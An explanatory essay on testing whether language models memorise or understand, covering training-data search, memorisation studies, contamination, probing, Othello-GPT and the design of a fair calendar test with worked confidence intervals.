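A search tool first builds a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the collection, sorted by the text that starts there, much as a dictionary sorts words. This puts all copies of a phrase next to one another, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list. Searching 6 trillion tokens takes about 43 halvings. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents the first tool to search a model's full training data while the user waits. In about 4.5 seconds, it marks the parts of an answer that appear word for word in the data and shows the documents that contain them.

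A match does not prove that the model memorised the passage, because some text is easy to predict. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages that a model completed exactly, although researchers had filtered them out of its training data. Given a list of American presidents that broke off at John Adams, the model continued with Jefferson and Madison and gave the right dates.

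In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, some from its training data and some too recent to be in it. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones. So roughly a quarter of the apparent recall of training passages was ordinary prediction.

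### How often models copy

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the output of three open models against their full training data and counted the outputs that contained a copied run of at least 50 tokens. A match that long is much less likely to occur just because the text is predictable. In the Wikipedia test, OLMo 2 reproduced 50 tokens for 0.74% of the training passages and 0.02% of the new ones.

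| What the model received | Outputs with a copied run of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence close in subject and style to its training text | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4% figure is for OLMo 3. Barmina and colleagues looked at 100 of its outputs with long matches, and 72 were coding exercises or other code. With everyday sentences, more than 99% of outputs had no long copy. However, all three models had only been pre-trained, and later training could make copying more or less common.

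Low averages can also hide extreme cases. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*.

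For passages covering 43% of the Harry Potter book, Llama had at least an even chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly. That probability is high for a sequence this long, since a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel in the same collection, the figure was 0.12%. As a check, the researchers tested books published after Llama's training data was collected. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, they found nothing that met even their lowest threshold for recall.

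Commercial chatbots can also reproduce their training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the recovery of four whole books, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Language models therefore keep more than general patterns from their training text.

### How much of the text is new

Another approach is to count the short word sequences in a model's output that never occur in its training data. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, did this for several tasks, including writing a line of poetry and solving a practical problem with everyday objects. They compared the models' output with the reference answers in each dataset, which stood in for ordinary human writing, and had GPT-4o rate the quality of each text. The table shows results for five-word sequences, with quality scored from 0 to 1.

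| | Poetry: new sequences | Poetry: quality | Objects: new sequences | Objects: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 36% | 0.63 | 60% | 0.91 |
| OLMo-7B | 41% | 0.39 | 52% | 0.46 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 71% | 0.62 | 56% | 0.62 |

The reference poems may score low on novelty partly because some of their lines are on the web. Even so, the models clearly weren't just copying sentences.

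This is weaker evidence against the parrot description than it looks, because stitching old pieces together also produces new sequences. A simple n-gram model that chose each word based on the previous two would write plenty of five-word sequences that nobody had written before, and so would a program that picked words at random. Padmakumar and colleagues found that raising the temperature made OLMo's text more novel but eventually reduced its quality. Their measure therefore combines the share of new sequences, *o*, with quality, *q*, as 2*oq*/(*o* + *q*), which is low if either is low. For example, gibberish with *o* = 1 and *q* = 0.05 scores about 0.1.

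Expert readers confirm that new wording is a poor guide to creativity. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in stories by people and models. In about 91% of their judgements on the most novel quarter of expressions, the writers did not label the expression "creative". They did give that label to "Even when you're here, you're not here", a human author's line made of very common word sequences.

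### When no exact match turns up

A search of the training text that finds nothing shows only that the same string of words is absent. In tests for *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace had trouble identifying the source of longer pieces of code with renamed variables. Renaming variables doesn't change what a program does, but it breaks the long match into short ones that many documents share.

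*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that tolerates changed, added and missing words. The researchers searched for 2,564 test questions in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens. Exact search flagged 338 of them. The more tolerant search flagged another 36, and the researchers confirmed 29 of these by hand. One question was to find the larger of two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11. The collection contained the same problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by its solution. The tool works word by word, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States" or find a thoroughly rewritten paragraph.

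Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training text for passages that matched test questions in content. They turned passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, found the passages closest to each question, and had another model judge the pairs. Every exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one match, as did 76% of the harder problems from the programming site CodeForces. The best standard filter for removing test questions caught only 6.5% of the matching pairs.

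For these figures, Spiesberger and colleagues counted a training passage as a match if it supplied the idea needed for the solution. One MBPP exercise, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which is routine teaching material for programmers. A match therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model recited the answer, just as a pupil who studies a worked example and then solves a similar problem isn't reciting. But the matches do show that these exercises were not far from the training text, so solving them is poor evidence of out-of-distribution ability.

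Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the other half, which the new training had not covered. On a related test of detective stories, the model stayed near 28%, not far above guessing. They call this shallow generalisation. It is clearly more than recall, since the model improved on questions it had not practised. But the lack of improvement on the detective stories is weak evidence that nothing carried over, because they may have been too hard for this model. After similar training on the programming test MBPP, its score on a different programming test rose from 55% to 67%.

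### Probing and intervention

Training text shows what a model could have copied. Researchers study what the model does with a particular prompt by looking at its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. Even a small model has about a thousand activations per token at each layer, or stage of processing.

A probe is a simple program that predicts a fact about a text from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. For example, a probe might multiply each number by a weight, add up the results, and predict that a sentence's subject is plural if the total is above zero. The researcher sets the weights using sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, then tests the probe on new sentences. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain information about whether the subject is plural.

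Probes are easy to over-interpret. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model to distinguish maths problems from trivia questions, and it was right 99.75% of the time. A classifier given only the words in each prompt was right 96% of the time. The probe may mostly have detected that maths problems use different words, so its accuracy does not show that the model has separate states for reasoning and recall.

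Information can also be present without affecting the answer, so researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as it should. In "The keys to the cabinet ___", the next word should be "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at choosing the right verb form, so the model was using that information.

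Millière and Buckner also describe how to investigate an error. Suppose a model writes "are" after a singular subject. The researcher checks whether the probe reads "plural", shifts the activations towards "singular", and runs the model again. If the model now writes "is", it had probably recorded the subject as plural rather than failing to record its number at all.

The intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes are not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. In studies that Millière and Buckner cite, the validity of the steps was sometimes unrelated to whether the answer was correct, and some models did better after training on steps that made no sense.

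### The Othello model

The best-known intervention experiment involves Othello, a board game in which placing a disc can flip several of the opponent's discs. A list of moves therefore doesn't state who holds each square. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on such lists, without giving it the board or the rules.

Researchers trained a model on Othello moves and found that probes could read the state of the board from its activations. When they changed the activations to flip a square, the model's internal record no longer matched the moves it had received, and its next moves changed to fit the altered board. The strong parrot claim rules out this kind of internal state.

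Millière and Buckner report later work suggesting that Othello-GPT tracks the board with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one compact, consistent method. This is a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right result. One such rule, invented here for illustration, might be that a corner square keeps its colour once someone has played there.

Such a patchwork of local rules is still more than word co-occurrence, because changing the recorded board changes the model's moves. But there is good reason to expect errors in unusual positions, where fewer of the rules apply or more of them conflict. The chess models that made illegal moves on randomly arranged boards fit this expectation, although nobody has shown that a patchwork of local rules caused their errors.

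### Several steps in a row

Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 study by Y. Wu and colleagues, who trained a transformer to trace variables through chains of assignments. For example, if a program sets *a* to 7, *b* to *a* and *c* to *b*, the model has to follow the chain to find the value of *c*. The model used shallow shortcuts at first, but with more training it developed a general method that passed information along the chain whatever the variables or values were. Interventions confirmed that it relied on this method.

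That model was trained on artificial programs, but results for models trained on ordinary language are more mixed. On some tasks, such models attach matching internal labels to a thing and its properties, which is one way to track who has the key in a story. G. Kim and colleagues (2025), also cited by Millière and Buckner, studied how language models handle syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They found a mechanism that works regardless of subject matter, but other parts of the model can override it when the logic conflicts with what the model has learned about the world.

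People make similar mistakes. Many accept the argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, although it doesn't follow from the premises. A familiar association overriding a general method might also explain why some models recommended walking to the car wash despite having the information that the car has to be there. This is a guess, because no one looked for such a mechanism in the car wash studies.

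Other evidence supports the sceptics more directly. In *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten small open models on 500 invented facts. In one, a film director, Paxton, pitches a film to a producer, Helen, and an actor, Blake. The models could complete 76% to 87% of the training sentences exactly, but when asked who filled a particular role, they gave the exact answer only 10% to 24% of the time. Some practice with the question format raised this to only 16% to 31%.

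But the model was trained in only one direction. In the example, it was given "Film director Paxton presented" and had to complete the sentence. To answer the question about the director, it had to go the other way, from the rest of the sentence to "Paxton". Language models often fail to reverse facts they learned in training, a weakness known as the reversal curse. So Ma and colleagues have good evidence that a model can store a sentence without being able to use everything in it, but much less evidence about whether a model can identify the director when the sentence is in its prompt.

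### A model of the world

Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that language models produce text without any model of the world. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a model of the world. Millière and Buckner start with a minimal definition, under which it is a set of internal states whose relations mirror those among things outside the system and whose accuracy the system depends on. Othello-GPT seems to meet this definition, so a system trained only on sequences of symbols can acquire a model of the world in this minimal sense, at least when its world is a board game.

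A stricter definition of a world model requires it to be consistent throughout, and the bag of heuristics is evidence against that. Another requires the system to plan with it by trying out possible futures before acting. Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT plays through future moves to find a winning one.

The everyday world is also much harder to reconstruct from text than an Othello board. A complete list of moves determines the position of every disc, while a description of a kitchen leaves out most of what is in it. Researchers still disagree about whether large language models have internal maps of the everyday world and rely on them. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that a particular chatbot has a good map, but can no longer argue that predicting text could never produce one.

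None of this settles whether a model grasps meaning. Othello-GPT can track every disc without connecting the game to two people at a table or to the wish to win. People who think meaning requires such connections can accept all the results about its internal board and still deny that it grasps meaning. The results are stronger evidence that it does if meaning depends on how internal states relate to one another.

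Experience is even harder to detect. To train a probe for plural subjects, a researcher needs sentences whose subjects are known to be plural. A probe for pain would need cases in which the model is known to be in pain, and no such cases are known. A probe trained on text about pain would detect the topic instead.

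## How to design a fair test

Few people who argue about a transcript can search the model's training text or alter its activations, but almost anyone can ask the model more questions. A critic and an admirer can agree beforehand on what the answers would show, although they have no settled standard to follow. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards institute NIST invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, says consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

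In a hypothetical example, someone posts a transcript in which they describe a made-up calendar with nine months of 41 days, and a chatbot correctly works out which date falls 100 days after another. An admirer says the model understands the calendar, while a critic says it is a stochastic parrot that got lucky or had seen the puzzle before.

### Agreeing on the claim

"It understands the calendar" is too vague to test, so the two of them first need a claim that a test could contradict. They might settle on the claim that the model, given the month lengths of an unfamiliar calendar, can work out which date falls a certain number of days after another.

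Benchmarks for language models often lack an agreed definition of the ability they test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that about 78% defined the ability, but almost half of those definitions were contested. One remedy Bean and colleagues suggest is to state what does not count, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

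Next, each side writes down what it expects and what would change its mind. The critic predicts that the model will get fewer than 20% of the questions about a new calendar right, mostly because it will give the date in the ordinary calendar. The critic agrees to drop the strong parrot claim if the score is clearly above 60%. The admirer predicts that the model will do almost as well as with the ordinary calendar, and agrees to concede that familiarity matters if the gap is clearly more than 5 percentage points.

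Scientists call this arrangement an adversarial collaboration. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered it out of frustration with debates in which each side ignored the other's evidence. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists four steps: identify the exact disagreement, agree on what evidence would resolve it, work together to gather it, and publish jointly whatever the result.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Nearly all would do it again, and most thought the result was better than their usual work. But only about a third reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted, and nobody said the results favoured the other side. Written predictions make it harder to reinterpret a defeat. The participants also recommended a neutral arbiter whom both sides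 trust. Nobody who had abandoned a project replied, so the survey may make the method look easier than it is.

### Writing the questions

The calendar in the transcript is no longer suitable because it is online with the answer. The arbiter therefore makes up another one with eleven months, in which odd-numbered months have 33 days and even-numbered months have 38. A short program draws 40 starting dates and intervals at random, keeping only dates that exist in both calendars and intervals that cross the end of a month. Each question has an ordinary and a made-up version, which differ only in the list of month lengths at the top.

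One question asks for the date 20 days after the 30th of month 3. In the ordinary calendar, month 3 has 31 days, so the answer is the 19th of month 4 (30 + 20 − 31 = 19). In the made-up calendar, month 3 has 33 days, so the answer is the 17th (30 + 20 − 33 = 17). The two answers differ for every question, so these are paired items, and a model has to use the right calendar for each version to do well on both. A model that ignores the new month lengths will answer "19th" in the made-up calendar, so graders can identify the mistake from the answer.

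In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) got useful evidence from wrong answers in this way. Zhang described imaginary worlds, including one in which force equals mass times velocity, to three leading models. In the hardest world, the models almost never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but they often calculated its size using real physics. A score alone would not have shown that the models followed some of the new rules and used familiar ones for the rest.

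Drawing the numbers at random prevents either side from choosing convenient ones. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that people take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it would do with larger numbers.

The two versions should also be about equally hard. Subtracting 33 is no harder than subtracting 31, and both prompts list all the month lengths, so neither relies on outside knowledge. Easy arithmetic also helps. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) used examples that were as easy and unambiguous as possible, to measure the effect of the instructions and not skill at the task.

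### Checking that the model has understood the task

A model might do badly on the made-up version because it didn't grasp the new rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) checked for this by adding a much easier question to each altered task. Before drawing conclusions from addition in base nine, for instance, they checked whether the model knew which number follows a given one. In base nine, 20 comes right after 18 because there is no digit 9.

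For the calendar, the arbiter can ask how many days month 8 has, or which day follows the 33rd of month 5. If the model gets these wrong, its low score on the main questions is weak evidence about whether it can calculate dates. The model would still have failed, since the prompt gave the rules clearly, but not in the way the critic predicted.

*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) shows how much this can matter. The paper uses a memory test called *n*-back, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. Other researchers had concluded from GPT-3.5's poor results that its working memory holds about three items, much like a person's.

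Hu and Lewis had each model name the letter it was comparing with the current one. Four fairly small models named the right letter every time when *n* was 1, but only 8% to 22% of the time when *n* was 2 or 3. The weakest of them kept naming the letter one place back, regardless of the instructions. It also failed to give two correct answers in a row during ten practice rounds with feedback. If a person did this, an experimenter would conclude that they had misunderstood the task. GPT-3.5 was in a middle group that tended to start with the right task and drift towards an easier one.

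Psychologists routinely give people examples and practice rounds. A model that gets only one written instruction is taking a harder test than they are.

### Looking for earlier exposure

The arbiter should search the web and open collections of training text for a calendar with months of 33 and 38 days. Even if the search misses one, the model is very unlikely to have memorised the answers, because a program draws the starting dates and intervals just before the test.

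The type of question is much less likely to be new. *SPAN* (2025) is a benchmark of date questions across real calendars. Its templates give today's date in one calendar, and the model must work out the date some days or weeks later in another. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) tested models on the Japanese calendar and found that the leading ones could do basic conversions, while most models struggled with harder tasks.

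Practice with similar questions affects what a success would prove. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has seen three school maths problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason its way through the next problem, while the second may solve it with something like muscle memory. Success on the calendar test would therefore rule out recall of the answers, but not a well-practised procedure applied to new numbers. The critic and the admirer should agree on this before they see any results.

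### Fixing the plan before the first run

Experiments on language models are so cheap that a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report only one. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it. The versions differed in the model, the prompt, the subject of the questions and the treatment of extreme answers. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. By choosing which ones to report, a researcher could have claimed that models anchor as people do, don't anchor at all, or move their estimates away from the number.

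Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. For the calendar test, a plan could be quite short:

- **Model:** the exact version and the dates of the test, since companies change models without changing their names.
- **Prompt:** the full text, including any instructions that come before the question.
- **Settings:** the default temperature and reasoning effort, with web search and code switched off.
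- **Runs:** five for each version of each question, every one in a new conversation.
- **Scoring:** a program accepts the right day and month in any common format. Refusals count as wrong, and the report lists answers cut off by a length limit separately.
- **Earlier attempts:** every prompt and model that either side has already tried.

The model can't use code in this test, because writing a program to count the days would show a different ability. The temperature stays at its default because the transcript came from an ordinary chatbot. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because doing so changes the behaviour under test. For example, a model that answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time at the default temperature would answer it correctly every time at temperature zero.

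The arbiter can also publish a hash of the question file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. *The Model Says Walk* did this for each batch of questions before running any model on it. The paper originally required each scenario to get at least 4 out of 5 from raters for sounding natural. That rule would have excluded every scenario that passed the other checks, so the paper lowered the minimum to 3 and recorded the change. The decision was based on the ratings alone, so it could not have been a way of favouring a particular model.

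Some researchers think preregistration is pointless for experiments that cost a dollar and take half a minute. Vaccaro argues that these experiments need it more, because nothing else limits how often researchers can retry until they get a result they like. A more serious objection is that someone could experiment in private and then register only the version that worked. Vaccaro's template includes a history of earlier attempts, but a dishonest person could leave some out. The arbiter's random draw in the calendar test gives better protection, because neither side knows the questions in advance.

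### Testing people and publishing every answer

A gap between the two versions is hard to interpret unless people have tried them too. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human comparison. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) recommends giving people and models similar tasks and instructions. People should therefore get the same list of month lengths and the same practice questions as the model, plus pen and paper if the model can write out intermediate steps. Each person should see only one version of any question.

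*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of people in the human comparison group, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they had. The same details would help in tests of understanding, because forty accountants with calculators would set a very different standard from forty people answering on their phones during a bus ride.

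Finally, the arbiter publishes all 400 answers with the prompts and the scoring program. Other people can then find scoring mistakes or notice a pattern that neither side had thought of. They should treat such a pattern as an idea for the next test, since anyone who looks through 400 answers will find some pattern.

If the model's output includes intermediate steps, those should be public too. Nwadike and colleagues want evaluations to judge the steps as well as the answers. But written steps can be unreliable, so it is safer to score only the dates and use the steps for ideas about what went wrong. Asking the model to check its own work would not help much. In Zhang's experiments, when the earlier stages contained an error, the model's review listed no errors at least two-thirds of the time.

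### How little one run shows

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. The usual method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed score, where the standard error measures how much the score would vary if someone repeated the test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this method works badly for small tests. For example, if a model answers all ten questions on a test correctly, the calculated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though the model might still get other questions wrong.

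The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method avoids this by finding the success rates that are compatible with the result. After *n* successes in *n* runs, the lower limit is the rate *p* for which *p*ⁿ = 0.025. At any lower rate, *n* successes in a row would happen less than 2.5% of the time.

| Correct answers | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 0 of 1 | 0% to 97.5% |
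| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 72 of 72 | 95% to 100% |

A single answer, right or wrong, is therefore compatible with almost any success rate on that question. Showing that a model is right at least 95% of the time takes 72 correct answers in a row. Professional studies can also have too few trials. Zhang ran each model five times in each imaginary world, and all three models failed every time in the hardest one. For any one of them, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 52%.

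Exact intervals are usually a little wider than necessary, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives 72% to 100% after 10 successes in 10 runs. Both intervals assume that the person reports every run, so neither applies if someone posts only the best of many attempts.

### Two hundred answers to forty questions

In the invented test, the model gets 98% of the comprehension checks right. It scores 96% on the ordinary version and 81% on the made-up version, or 162 correct answers out of 200. This is how the 162 are spread over the 40 made-up questions:

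| Correct answers in five runs | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| 5 | 26 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

Five answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the 200 answers are not independent pieces of evidence. If a model always repeated itself, the last four runs of each question would add no information. Treating the answers as independent would give a standard error of √(0.81 × 0.19 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval from 76% to 86%, which is too narrow.

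Miller's solution is to calculate the accuracy for each question and treat those 40 figures as the data. Their standard deviation here is 0.3, so the standard error is 0.3/√40, or about 4.7 points. The interval is 81% ± 9.3 points, or about 72% to 90%. That is nearly twice as wide as the interval calculated as if all 200 answers were independent. The 200 answers give about as much precision as single answers to 68 different questions. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles the problem by resampling whole questions instead of individual answers.

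A similar problem arises when several questions share a passage of text. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

The same reasoning shows how to improve the test. If *B* is the variance in the model's true success rate from one question to another, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same question, the standard error for *n* questions with *K* runs each is

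√((*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*).

More runs reduce only the second term. In the example, *B* is about 0.074 and *W* about 0.083, so even unlimited runs would narrow the margin only from 9.3 points to 8.4. Doubling the questions to 80, with five runs each, would narrow it to 6.6. For larger tests, NIST recommends statistical models that also estimate how hard each question is, and has tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

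The gap between the versions needs its own confidence interval. Miller advises anyone comparing two models to subtract their scores question by question, and the same method works for two versions of a question. If the 40 differences also have a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval for the 15-point gap is about 6 to 24 points.

These intervals are only approximate. Bowyer and colleagues found that even with 100 questions, 95% intervals calculated in the usual way captured the true value only 92.5% of the time. With 40 questions, a true 95% interval would probably be somewhat wider than the one calculated this way.

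### What each side may conclude

The bottom of the interval is 72%, well above the agreed limit of 60%, so the critic should drop the strong parrot claim. Guessing cannot explain the score, because a random guess at the day of the month would be right about one time in 35. Recall cannot explain it either, because the questions were new and the right answers differed from those for the ordinary calendar.

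The admirer may say that the transcript was not a fluke, since the model usually gets such questions right. But the admirer also predicted a gap of no more than about 5 points, and the interval starts at 6. Because those numbers are so close, the admirer could reasonably ask for another 40 questions before conceding. If the gap stayed at 15 points and the differences were as varied as before, the new interval would run from about 8 to 22.

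The wrong answers help to explain the gap. If 24 of the 38 mistakes on the made-up version match the date in the ordinary calendar, the critic can fairly say that familiar rules sometimes override the ones in the prompt. Someone who uses the model for an unusual accounting year should then check its dates. If the mistakes were scattered, slips in arithmetic would be a better explanation.

If people taking the same test fall from 95% to 84%, most of the model's gap may come from the difficulty anyone has with an unfamiliar calendar. If people score 95% with both calendars, the model has a weakness that they don't share.

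All 40 questions used the same calendar, so neither side can conclude much about other calendars. A broader claim would need many calendars, preferably a new one for each question. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliability, which means that a test gives consistent results, from validity, which means that it measures what it is supposed to measure. More runs and more questions improve reliability. But if the critic thinks that understanding a calendar requires having lived through a winter, no number of date questions will be a valid test of it.

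The two may still disagree about how the model gets its answers. The critic says the model has learned a procedure, "add the days, then subtract the length of the month", and just fills in new lengths. The admirer says it can work from whatever rules it is given. The first test cannot settle this, because it changed only the numbers.

To separate them, the arbiter can write questions in which the procedure itself changes. In a second made-up calendar, the length of a month depends on the weekday it begins on. Months that begin on Monday through Thursday have 33 days, and the others have 38. Suppose month 4 begins on a Wednesday and the task is to find the date 80 days after the 10th of that month. Month 4 has 33 days, so month 5 begins on a Monday and also has 33. The answer is the 24th of month 6, since 10 + 80 − 33 − 33 = 24. Someone who kept the earlier rule, with 38 days in month 4 and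 33 in month 5, would get the 19th.

These questions take more steps, so a lower score might only show that longer calculations are harder. The arbiter needs a comparison set from the first made-up calendar that takes about as many steps, for example by asking for both the date and the day of the week after two months have ended. People should try both sets. The critic expects the model to score much lower on the new set than on the comparison set and to give many answers that follow the old rule, while the admirer expects roughly equal scores. If the model does well, the critic could still suggest that it was trained on calendars of this kind, but would have to say which ones and look for them.

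### Questions to ask about a posted transcript

Most people who see a screenshot won't run hundreds of trials. They can still ask a few questions, whether the post makes the model look brilliant or foolish:

- What claim does the post support, and could a single example establish it?
- How many times did the person ask, and what happened the other times?
- Which model was it, with what settings, and could it search the web or run code?
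- Is the whole conversation available, including earlier turns and any hidden instructions?
- Can a reader check the answer without relying on the person who posted it?
- Had the question, or one very like it, been online before?
- Was the question clear, and did the model show that it had understood it?
- What does the model answer if someone changes the fact that decides the matter?
- How do people do on the same question under the same conditions?
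- What result would have led the person to post the opposite conclusion?
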